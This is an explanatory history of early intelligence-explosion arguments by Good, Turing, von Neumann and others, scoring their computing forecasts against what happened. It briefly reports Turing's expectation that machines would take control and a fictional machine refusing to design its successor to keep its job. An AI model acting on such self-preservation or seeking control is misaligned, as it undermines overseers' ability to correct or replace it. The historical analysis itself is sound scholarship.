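# Early arguments for an intelligence explosion, 1950s and 1960s, and how their forecasts about computing turned out

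## Computers, brains and the first forecasters in the 1950s

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that begins once machines can design better machines. John von Neumann and Alan Turing came near the idea around 1950, and the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the fullest early account of it in texts that appeared between 1951 and 1965. Good also made forecasts that can now be checked, sixty years later. He predicted how fast electronic parts would become, what an artificial brain would cost, how it would learn, how well machines would play games, and in what year the first "ultraintelligent machine" would exist, meaning a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity.

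What Good could reasonably expect depended on the machines of the day and on what physiologists then believed about the brain.

### Computers, from valves to transistors

Maurice Wilkes, who designed the EDSAC computer at Cambridge University, told BBC radio listeners in June 1951 that the electronic digital computers then in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand, though he probably meant only the British ones. Jones (2004) quotes at length from this talk and four others by British pioneers in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. EDSAC, which began working in May 1949, had 3,000 valves, or vacuum tubes, which are glass bulbs that use electrons from a heated element to switch a current on and off. In its early days it typically ran for only minutes between failures.

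Memory was the hardest part to build. Freddie Williams, the engineer who developed the memory of the Manchester University computers, said a designer had to store about half a million binary digits and reach any 20 or 40 of them within about a thousandth of a second. The Cambridge computer sent the digits as pressure waves down tubes of mercury and fed them back in at the near end. Williams stored them as charged spots on the face of a cathode-ray tube, a little over a thousand to a tube, so half a million digits would have needed some 500 tubes. The Manchester computers used fewer tubes and added slower storage. Access time also limited speed, because a machine that takes a thousandth of a second to fetch a number cannot carry out many more than a thousand steps a second.

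These machines still did useful work. Cambridge scientists used EDSAC to calculate the orbits of minor planets and the path of radio waves through the upper atmosphere. The cost of such a machine is harder to say, since Cambridge built EDSAC for itself. In a 1951 review of a textbook on computers, Good wished that the book had given some relative costs, and added that they might go out of date rather quickly.

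Within a year or two of the broadcasts, researchers, mainly American, had a memory made of thousands of small magnetic rings threaded on wires, and memory went from the least reliable part of a computer to the most reliable. IBM's 709 of 1957 still ran on vacuum tubes, but it performed 42,000 additions or 4,000 multiplications a second, according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *IBM 709 Data Processing System CPU*. Its successor, the 7090, used transistors, which switch a current inside a small piece of solid material and need no heated element. Engineers called these circuits solid-state electronics. IBM (1959) promised in the 7090's manual that the machine would have at least five times the internal speed of the 709 and cost less to install and operate.

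The Computer History Wiki's *IBM 7090* page lists a basic addition time of 4.4 microseconds (millionths of a second), a memory of about 32,000 words of 36 binary digits each, first deliveries in November 1959, and a price of at least $2.9 million. A personal web page, *IBM 709 and 7090/7094*, adds that the machine contained more than 50,000 transistors and rented for $63,500 a month. Its memory held about 1.2 million digits, more than twice what Williams had wanted in 1951, and reaching a word took about two microseconds, several hundred times faster than the thousandth of a second Williams had hoped for. Computers had also become more numerous, and the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (1961) reported several thousand large systems already built and thousands more on order.

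At a computer conference in Philadelphia in December 1958, Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that everyone now expected tenfold improvements in speed, and asked why nobody aimed to cut the cost to a fifth. Rex Rice of IBM expected new devices to put at least 10,000 logical elements on a square inch of surface. Good gave a lecture at IBM two weeks later, and his optimism about small, cheap, fast parts was not unusual at the time.

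Software had advanced less evenly. By 1959 there were programs that played draughts and chess to a limited standard, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a trainable network for recognising patterns, was attracting publicity. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early machine learning, follows three young researchers who were already working on programs that learned between 1950 and 1953. Other programs proved theorems in logic and geometry. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, admired a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If the triangle is AOB, with OA equal to OB, then it has the same sides as its mirror image BOA, so the two are congruent and the base angles must match. The proof needs no extra line, and Good thought that some such proofs were better than the programmers would have found. Machine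 translation was further behind. At the Philadelphia conference, V. E. Giuliano of Harvard was still proposing a system to test rules for turning Russian into English.

In 1958 Good wrote that the simulation of intelligence on computers had met with "some limited success". The argument for expecting much more relied more on a comparison between electronics and the brain than on the programs of the time.

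### The nerve cell as a component

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) describes the nerve cell, or neuron, in a way typical of its time. A neuron has a cell body with fibres branching out from it. One of them, the axon, carries output to other neurons and meets their input fibres, the dendrites, at junctions called synapses. Some synapses stimulate the receiving cell and others inhibit it. The cell fires if, over a suitable short period, the stimulations outnumber the inhibitions by more than a certain threshold. It fires at full strength or not at all, and for about a millisecond afterwards it cannot fire again.

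Good called the idea that a nerve cell either fires or stays silent a slight oversimplification. Its appeal to people who built computers is easy to see, because such a cell resembles a binary digit. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already used this resemblance in 1943. In their model, time moves in discrete steps and each cell is on or off at each step, so a net of cells works as a logical circuit.

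Drawing on anatomy, Good put the number of neurons at about ten billion in the whole brain, half of them in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and about a hundred billion in the entire nervous system. The estimate for the cortex dated from 1899 and had hardly changed since. He gave each cortical neuron between 20 and 80 dendrites. His 1962 essay instead assigns all ten billion neurons to the cortex, with perhaps a hundred dendrites each, while *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) returns to five billion. This twofold difference matters little in arguments that span many powers of ten. The number of synapses was less certain. Good wrote of "thousands" per neuron in the monograph, then mentioned that a speaker at a recent engineering meeting had suggested 300,000. An estimate of what an artificial brain would require could therefore have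 been wrong by a factor of a hundred if it was based on connections instead of cells.

A neuron that needs a millisecond to recover can fire at most about a thousand times a second. The IBM 7090 could do more than 200,000 additions a second, each requiring a series of switchings, so electronic parts were already far faster than nerve cells. But the brain had some 200,000 neurons for every transistor in the machine, and a great many of them worked at the same time, whereas the computer carried out its instructions one after another. Good thought this "parallel working" was probably one advantage the brain had over existing computers. Most of the forecasts start from this comparison. They are about how much faster the parts would get, what ten billion of them would cost, and whether enough speed could make up for having fewer.

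### The people

Good recalled in 1962 that most scientists in 1950 had denied that intelligent machinery was feasible, and that speakers at computing symposia kept repeating that a computer does only what its program tells it to do. People who knew the machines well disagreed about this in the 1951 broadcasts. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, insisted that a computer follows instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester project, had reservations about this view, and Turing rejected it. According to Jones, Turing told listeners that it was not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains, and that by the end of the century a machine could probably give typed answers that were extremely hard to tell from a person's.

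Turing (1912–1954) had worked out the theory of a universal computing machine in 1936 and spent the war breaking German naval ciphers. The University of Auckland's chronology, *Alan Turing*, gives 1945 as the date of both his plan for the ACE computer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and von Neumann's draft design for the American EDVAC. Von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician at Princeton, also lectured in 1948 and 1949 on machines that build other machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, lists those lectures and a 1951 text by Turing as forerunners of Good's argument. Another of von Neumann's remarks survives only through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled, in a tribute printed in 1958, a conversation about technical progress accelerating towards a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could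 not continue as before.

McCulloch was an American neurophysiologist. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Both men mattered to Good mainly for the idea that one theory might cover both nerves and circuits. They disagreed about who had thought of it, and Wiener told Good that the McCulloch–Pitts model rested on his own earlier, unpublished work.

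Good was born Isadore Jacob Gudak in London in 1916. He was the Cambridgeshire chess champion of 1939 and took a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, reconstructs the years that followed from declassified papers. In May 1941 Good joined Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, and worked under Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher. In 1943 he moved to Newman's section, which used an electronic machine called Colossus against enciphered teleprinter messages. *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a short biography from the IEEE Computer Society, lists him as one of seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus. He then spent three years with Newman at Manchester, while the computer there was being built, and eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Almost nothing about his time at GCHQ is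 public.

Good was one of the first people to use electronic computing machines, so he had watched them improve from the beginning. He had also learned from Turing to treat a probability as a degree of belief that shifts with the evidence, and to put a number on it even when the evidence was thin. His forecasts therefore come with odds and ranges, which makes them easier to score.

According to the IEEE Computer Society, Good also spent a few weeks in 1958 and 1959 as a consultant to IBM, to work on information retrieval and evaluate the perceptron. He gave the lecture at IBM's research laboratory on 17 December 1958 during this visit. He later held posts at the Admiralty Research Laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States and Trinity College, Oxford, before settling at Virginia Tech in 1967. He died in 2009.

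### Five texts and their dates

The earliest of the texts is Good's (1951) review of Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*. Good wondered, in a few lines of the review, about a machine that could do its own programming. Two lectures, an essay and a long monograph followed.

| Text | Spoken or drafted | Printed | Forecasts run from |
|---|---|---|---|
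| Review of Hartree's book | no separate date | 1951 | 1951 |
| "Could a Machine Make Probability Judgments?" | lecture, January 1958 | 1959 | January 1958 |
| *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* | lecture, 17 December 1958 | 2 June 1959 | December 1958 |
| *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* | not before 1961, to judge by its references | 1962 | 1962 |
| *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | talks, October 1962 and January 1963; draft, April 1963; amended May 1964 | 1965 | April 1963 |

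The delay between a lecture and its publication is easy to overlook. The "next twenty years" in the January 1958 lecture end in January 1978, although the magazine that printed it is dated 1959. Good probably wrote up the IBM lecture promptly, since he calls a symposium of November 1958 "recent" in it. The delay was longer for the monograph, which Good had finished by May 1964. It came out in 1965, in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, and most later writers date its forecasts from that year.

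### How to score a forecast

A fair score depends on Good's exact words, because his confidence varied. He wrote that some things "may" or will "perhaps" happen, and that others "will surely" have happened. The score also depends on reading those words in their most natural sense. For instance, a single fast circuit on a laboratory bench does not fulfil a forecast about the speed of large computers. Finally, the score requires the date named in the forecast, the date the event happened, and the gap between the two.

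A ratio serves better than a count of years. Being five years late is a bad miss on a forecast for five years ahead and a small one on a forecast for fifty. The forecast horizon is the time between the making of a forecast and the date it names, and the error is the time that actually passed divided by that horizon:

error = (date it happened − date of forecast) ÷ (date named − date of forecast)

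A result of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, 2 means the thing took twice as long as forecast, and 0.5 means it took half as long. Good thought about error in much the same way, and in the IBM lecture he gave one estimate as a number of years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2".

The starting date now makes a visible difference to the error. Suppose the monograph forecasts a development for 1980 and it arrives in 2000. The development took 37 years from the 1963 draft, against a forecast of 17, so the forecast was off by a factor of 2.2. It took 35 years from publication in 1965, against a forecast of 15, which raises the factor to 2.3. A printing delay of a year or two distorts the result more when the forecast horizon is short.

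If a predicted event has still not happened, the ratio is only a minimum, and it grows every year. Forecasts that name no date have no ratio. For example, Hartree predicted in his book, without giving a date, that decimal numbers would probably replace binary ones in general-purpose computers. In his review, Good accepted that this might hold for machines that only calculate, but he expected binary to remain more convenient for logic and pure mathematics. Binary won nearly everywhere, so Hartree was wrong and Good conceded too much.

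## The argument that machines would design better machines

The 1951 review in which Good defended binary numbers against Hartree also contains his earliest remarks about machines overtaking people. Hartree had found it an exciting question whether machines would one day think for themselves. Good took this to mean handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* he replied that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though less conveniently, since they needed only a suitable program and some stored random numbers. He added that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to their superior once it "could do its own programming".

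Good gave no reason for choosing that threshold, which proved too loose. By the late 1950s compilers were turning mathematical formulas into machine instructions, known in the trade as automatic programming, but this had not brought any computer close to human intellect. Good still regarded the remark as the start of his argument. In a note to his 1962 essay, he cited that page of the review, along with the IBM lecture, for the claim that science would develop explosively.

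### Turing, von Neumann and McCulloch

Also in 1951, Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a radio discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. He disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine that thinks for them. Once machines had begun to think, he expected them before long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*), and he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Both reasons concern learning, and he did not describe any machine building a successor. The pace of improvement in his account therefore depends on how much a given machine can learn, which he did not estimate.

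Von Neumann's lectures of 1948 and 1949 discussed machines that build other machines. Such a machine ordinarily makes simpler ones, since it has to contain a description of the product as well as the means of making it. Von Neumann called this process degenerative, but held that above a certain level of complexity it was no longer the rule. In the 1949 lectures he added that above a critical size the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Good used both of those terms nine years later. It is unclear whether he took them from von Neumann, since the 1949 lectures were not published until 1966. Von Neumann was writing about complexity and reproduction, however, and a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent.

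McCulloch, in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, explained the scheme for a self-reproducing machine to a New York conference in September 1952. The machine combines a general-purpose computer that reads instructions from a tape, an assembling machine that picks up components from its surroundings, and a device that copies the tape. It builds a duplicate of itself, gives the duplicate a copy of the tape and releases it. The duplicate loses nothing because the machine copies the tape instead of working out its own description afresh. McCulloch added that such a machine could learn, so it could also make machines "better adapted to its environment".

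McCulloch described a machine designing a better machine seven years before Good's lecture appeared, but he meant it as an account of evolution. He suggested that people are themselves robots descended from simpler robots. Their evolution took a very long time, and McCulloch made no claim about pace. His main interest was in machines that could learn the rules of chess from opponents who stopped playing after an illegal move.

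The remark about a "singularity" that Ulam remembered von Neumann making is a different sort of claim from any of these. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Ulam's recollection and observes that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who did much to spread the term, thought superhuman intellect was essential to the idea. As Ulam reports it, von Neumann described a trend and where it appeared to lead, but he gave no date and, unlike Good, no cause for the acceleration, so a sceptic has very little to test.

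### Good's three versions

Good's IBM lecture of December 1958 makes the argument in a few lines. Once people have designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can have it design a better one. Good wrote that at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur", and people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. The first step is true almost by definition, because "good enough" means able to design a better machine. The substantive claims are that people can build such a machine and that its successor will be a better designer as well as a better machine.

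Good's definition of learning, given elsewhere in the lecture, has the same structure. An organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to change its procedure in a way that tends to improve that procedure. Its method for making these changes is a procedure "of type II", which it may improve in turn, and so on. Good applied this definition to the layers of the cortex and did not connect it with the explosion, although his argument for the explosion requires a system that improves its own method of improvement.

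The 1962 essay describes how people might reach the first such machine. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good concluded that most of the work lies in building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

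This argument assumes that the longer evolution spent on a problem, the harder the problem is for an engineer. But Good had called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in the IBM lecture, and the time a blind process takes is a poor guide to what a designer will find difficult. The programs of 1962 were already evidence against the assumption. They could play draughts and prove theorems, which no lizard can do, but no machine could get about in the world as a lizard does. The step from baby to Newton is easier to believe, because the brains of geniuses are not much bigger than other people's.

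By 1965 the argument had taken the form of a deduction. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "any man however clever" in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

### The argument in steps

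Good left several of the steps out. Written in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore a better designer of machines than any person.
4. A still better machine is possible, and the first machine is able to design it.
5. The first machine does design it, and somebody or something builds it.
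6. The new machine is a better designer again, and further rounds follow quickly.
7. Machine intelligence therefore rises rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The premise that people can build an ultraintelligent machine, which the forecasts address, is stronger than the argument requires. A machine that excelled at designing machines but was very bad at poetry would be enough, so an explosion could begin before any machine met Good's definition.

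Almost everyone would agree that designing a machine is an intellectual activity. But building one also takes factories, materials and tests, and even a clever designer has to wait for them.

The comparison with "any man however clever" is weaker than it looks, because no single person designed the IBM 7090. A large company did, drawing on decades of other people's work, and a machine might outclass every engineer in that company and still be slower than all of them together. Good's 1962 essay contains a partial answer, which is that several machines could link up and act as one without the slow speech that holds back a human committee. This assumes that people can afford several machines.

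If a machine is far better than people at designing machines, there is good reason to expect that it could design at least one machine better than itself. People designed it, so a far better designer ought to be able to improve on their work, unless they happened to hit on the best machine possible. The same reasoning gives much less support to a hundred further steps, since each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

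Good considered whether the machine would cooperate. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. His answer was to let the machine improve itself by adding new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition". This addresses a machine's reluctance to be replaced, but not the possibility that its owners decide not to ask for a better one.

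Good offered almost no argument that machines would improve quickly, only the words "clearly" and "unquestionably". If each generation of machines took ten years to design and build, every step above could hold and progress would still be too slow to call an explosion.

### How fast is explosive?

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This modest standard does not require infinite speed, or even growth that keeps accelerating.

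A simple equation helps to separate the possibilities. Let I stand for the level of machine intelligence and t for time, and suppose that the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached:

dI/dt = c·I^b

The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent b measures how strongly each gain feeds back into the next. When people of fixed ability do all the designing, b is 0 and the machines improve by the same amount every year. Once machines do the designing, b can rise above 0, which is the change Good's argument is about.

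If b is exactly 1, the solution is exponential growth, I = I₀·e^(ct), where I₀ is the starting level. For any other value of b it is

I^(1−b) = I₀^(1−b) + (1−b)·c·t

When b is greater than 1, the right-hand side falls to zero and I becomes infinite at t = I₀^(1−b) ÷ ((b−1)·c). The table shows how much the exponent matters, with c set in every row so that the first doubling takes one year.

| b | Each later doubling takes | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold rise |
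|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the one before | 1,023 years |
| 1/2 | 1.41 times as long as the one before | 75 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years |
| 2 | half as long as the one before | just under 2 years, and infinity at 2 years |

Machines would leave human intelligence behind as long as the value of I kept rising, so this happens eventually in every row of the table. To meet Good's definition of explosive, the rise must also be fast for a while. Exponential growth with a short doubling time is enough, and so is b = 1/2 with a large enough c. In the second case, if the first doubling took a week, a thousandfold rise would take 75 weeks. Only a mathematical singularity requires b above 1. Good did not predict one, and a real machine would run out of matter and energy first, so showing that growth cannot be infinite does not refute him. If b and c were both small, however, machines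 would keep improving for centuries at a pace people could live with, and the 1965 deduction does not rule that out.

Intelligence also has no natural unit, and Good did not choose a measure. If I grows at a constant rate, then b = 0, but measuring intelligence by I² instead gives b = 1/2 for the same history. Using the logarithm of I turns exponential growth into a straight line. A claim about b therefore means little unless it specifies how I is measured, for example by calculations per second, problems solved or marks in a test.

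### A curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

In 1960, between Good's lecture at IBM and his essay, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted an equation of this kind to the population of the world. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes the result as a surprisingly accurate model of population history. It used 24 estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

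N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is the growth equation with b at about 2.01. The population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, and it doubles each time the number of years left until then halves. The three gave a margin of five and a half years either way. The formula puts the population at 2.8 billion at the beginning of 1960, but the true figure was about 3 billion.

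The forecast held up for a long time. Science printed two batches of letters about it in 1961, and in 1987 it published a note by Stuart Umpleby, of George Washington University, entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, Willms found that the population was still ahead of the forecast. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence between the forecast and the actual population to around 2000. By then the formula gave 6.9 billion people, against an actual 6.1 billion, and for 2020 it gave about 27 billion, against 7.8 billion. On the predicted doomsday, the population was a little over eight billion.

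*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure of the population forecast to the model's lack of any limit on resources. A limit must exist, but growth slowed because families had fewer children as they became richer and better educated, not because the population reached that limit. The growth rate peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, so the feedback that was supposed to drive the curve had failed some thirty years before the total population departed from it. In a curve of machine progress, b can also change, and the level may still appear to fit for decades afterwards. Machines differ from families in one relevant way, which is that a company that makes money from its machines can buy more of them, whereas richer parents did not have more children.

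### Can a machine do more than its designer put in?

Good's critics in the 1950s were less concerned with growth rates than with whether a machine could exceed its maker at all. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics, asked this in the title of a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?". According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a group of Ashby's papers, he answered yes, provided that the machine can use information from its own experience. Its surroundings then contribute to the design, and the result can contain more than the designer supplied.

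Ashby's 1956 paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* explained how this might work. He regarded intelligence as selection, reasoning that anybody can produce possible answers at random and the hard part is picking the right one. Suppose a man chooses which of two plumbers to telephone, which is one yes-or-no choice. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which amounts to 15.6 such choices, so a small selection has led to a much larger one. In the same way, a designer can specify the test a solution must pass and leave the machine to try possibilities until one passes. Ashby had built a device that worked like this, the Homeostat, which drew on about 300,000 random settings until four needles came to rest in the middle. He had not foreseen in detail which settings would succeed.

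Ashby knew that this method could take too long. He estimated that choosing the best next two moves for each side from a middling chess position would mean searching about 6^40 possibilities, which would take nearly a billion billion years at a million a second. Splitting a problem into parts can greatly reduce the search. If a solution has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, there are 100^1000 combinations, but a machine that can settle each part separately needs only 100,000 trials. At one trial a second, it would finish in little more than a day. So there is no barrier in principle to a machine outdoing its designer, but how quickly it could do so depends on how far the problem can be divided into independent parts. Computers can be divided only partly, because engineers design the memory and the circuits separately but each affects the other.

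The best-known dispute on the subject was over a program that played draughts. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this made them both effective and dangerous. The program chose its moves by weighting various features of the position. It periodically stopped playing to review past games and look for weights that better fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it clearly played better than the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had completely effective control over it.

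Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, replied in Science that September. According to the excerpts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's own, or were derived from them by rules the programmer had set.

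Samuel was mostly right that machines have no will of their own, but wrong that their skill is limited to what the programmer puts in. He gave his checkers program a rule for adjusting its weights, and the program used it to find weights that beat him. He would not have needed the rule if he could have worked out those weights himself. Even if Samuel was right about everything else, his reply does not defeat Good's argument, because a machine with no will of its own can still design a better machine when somebody tells it to. The reply is a stronger objection to Wiener's fear of losing control, though a programmer may dislike some of the aims that follow from the rules.

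Wiener also thought there was a limit, in that for a long time the brain would remain better than the machine at some level, even if that level kept rising. Samuel commented on another of Wiener's papers some two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he acknowledged that computers were taking over many tasks that people had thought of as their own, but he still called Wiener's concern with the dangers an obsession.

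### Cheaper brains

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, editor of a well-known book on computers, said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

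He did not explain where the factor of two came from. The closest he came to giving a reason was the claim in the 1962 essay that Newton's brain would cost little more than anybody else's. But there is no example of a brain far beyond Newton's from which to estimate the cost of going further.

A better answer to Bowden, and one that does not depend on price, comes from a point the philosopher David Chalmers made in 2010. Reproduction reliably produces human intelligence, but people cannot keep refining it to produce greater intelligence. Engineers can revise a machine. They can also copy one that is already trained, whereas every new person needs some twenty years of teaching.

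### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Good himself raised the serious objection that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might run into "insuperable problems of organisation" and become mentally unbalanced. He compared this to a business or country being too large. This would explain why genius seems close to madness and why people are not much cleverer than they are.

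Good preferred explanations for the limits of human intelligence that would not apply to machines. He suggested that people often treat young geniuses badly, that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and that a larger head would make its owner top-heavy. He therefore thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling for machines. If there was one, he expected any explosion in science to come from specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to remove it.

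"Odds on" means only that he thought it more likely than not. This seems inconsistent with the "unquestionably" in the same essay, but he used that word about what would happen after people had built a machine at least as able as Newton.

An editor of the book in which the essay appeared added a different doubt in square brackets. The editor suggested that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make any progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the main philosophical objection to Good is now based on the same idea, that progress may slow down without any ceiling because the remaining problems are harder.

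David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, developed this objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to stay fast for a long time, and that research in most fields does not sustain such growth. One of his main pieces of evidence is a 2020 finding by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Engineers kept up the pace only by adding people. If the number of researchers were held fixed in the growth equation, b would therefore be below 1.

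The strongest reply is that, even if the figures are right and ideas become steadily harder to find, growth can still run away as long as the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, each doubling would provide twice as many researchers for a task that had become 15 per cent harder, and the next doubling would take a little under three-fifths of the time. That corresponds to a b of about 1.8.

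This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers finish in half the time, which is seldom true. Researchers have to wait for experiments and new factories, and Thorstad argues that any part of the work that cannot be sped up will limit the speed of the whole. He adds that components cannot keep shrinking forever. These bottlenecks are harder to answer than the rest of his case, and evidence about them has to come from watching AI systems do research.

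He also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power, since each fixed gain in a program's chess rating, for example, has required multiplying its computing power. This comparison again depends on the choice of unit. A fixed gap in chess ratings represents fixed odds of winning, so the scale is itself close to logarithmic, and a steady rise on it is compatible with exponential growth on another measure. The chess figures don't show whether a designer of machines improves on the scale of the ratings or on that of the computing power.

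## Electronic parts a million times as fast as nerve cells

Good's argument depends on a first machine that can design machines well, and he expected one within decades mainly because of progress in electronics. In the IBM lecture of December 1958, he acknowledged that the huge number of neurons in the cortex was an argument against early success. But he said that electronic units might work more reliably than neurons and "perhaps a million times as fast in ten years time", and that very small, inexpensive units would exist. A fast enough unit could do the work of many neurons in turn, so a machine might need far fewer units than a brain has neurons.

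### A million times as fast as what?

Good did not specify in this sentence what the electronic units would be faster than, but he almost certainly meant neurons. The previous sentence is about neurons, and in the 1962 essay he wrote that future components would operate "some million times as fast as a neuron". In the 1965 monograph he again gave computers a likely million-fold advantage over the brain, this time in pulses per second.

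Read on its own, the sentence could mean a million times as fast as the electronics of 1958, which would have been a wild forecast. According to *Lightning*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), manufacturers could then readily produce computers that ran at one megacycle, or a million steps a second. Parts of some machines under construction would run at close to fifty megacycles, and existing components could reach at most three hundred. A million times one megacycle is 10¹² steps a second, or one step per picosecond, in which time light travels 0.3 millimetres. The fastest computer of 1969 ran at 36 megacycles, and the fastest desktop processors of recent years reach about 6,000. On this reading, desktop processors are still more than 150 times too slow after 68 years, and the error ratio is at least 6.8 and rising.

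Good had been vaguer eleven months earlier, in the January 1958 lecture that Computers and Automation (1959) printed in two parts. He expected machines made of random networks to be faster than brains but, with existing techniques, to have far fewer elementary components. He gave no figures or dates for either. The second part, mostly about how a machine might learn to judge chess positions, contains no forecast about components.

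### A nanosecond by 1968

Good estimated that a neuron takes about a millisecond to recover after firing. A millionth of that is a nanosecond, so the forecast amounts to a switching time of about a nanosecond by December 1968.

How bold Good's forecast was depends on the hardware used as the starting point. A production computer running at one megacycle already took steps a thousand times as often as a neuron can fire, so reaching a million times required another thousandfold increase. The increase required was twentyfold from the fifty-megacycle circuits then under construction, and only a little over threefold from the supposed limit of 300 megacycles.

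One component had already reached this speed. In February 1959, Computers and Automation published a survey of computer parts that included a silicon diode from the Sperry company with a switching time below one "millimicrosecond", now called a nanosecond. But an ordinary diode cannot amplify, so a signal weakens as it passes through a chain of them, and a computer also needs parts that restore the signal.

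Transistor circuits reached switching times of a nanosecond in 1968. The basic circuit in a computer is the gate, whose output depends on its inputs. One kind turns on only when all its inputs are on. Blood (1971), in *MECL System Design Handbook*, described the gates that Motorola sold as MECL (Motorola emitter-coupled logic). Most logic circuits of the time turned a transistor fully on, which filled it with charge that had to drain away before the transistor could turn off. An emitter-coupled circuit avoids this delay by steering a current between transistors without turning any of them fully on, but it draws power all the time.

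The table gives Blood's figures for the first three families. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one binary digit, and its toggle rate is how often it can change state. The last column is the millisecond figure for a neuron divided by the gate delay.

| Family | Year | Gate delay | Flip-flop toggle rate | Times as fast as a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MECL I | 1962 | 8 nanoseconds | 30 million a second | 125,000 |
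| MECL II | 1966 | 4 nanoseconds | over 70 million, later 180 million | 250,000 |
| MECL III | 1968 | 1 nanosecond | over 300 million | 1,000,000 |

MECL III, a commercial product line, arrived in the tenth year after the lecture with exactly the speed Good had guessed, so the error ratio is 1.0. Blood called it significantly faster than any other family of digital logic. Its main users in 1971 were makers of test and communications equipment, but Good's forecast applied to electronic units whether or not anyone had built a computer from them.

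A gate delay is the time a signal takes to get through, whereas a neuron's millisecond is the wait before it can fire again. A stricter comparison therefore uses the electronic toggle rate, and 300 million a second is only 300,000 times a neuron's maximum of a thousand. Motorola's *MECL Integrated Circuits* (1974) describes operating frequencies approaching a gigahertz, a billion cycles a second, as feasible. By this test, Good's forecast came true about five years late or a little more, which makes the ratio roughly 1.5. However, most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second or less, so their actual pace was far easier to beat than their maximum.

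### A billion pulses a second by 1980

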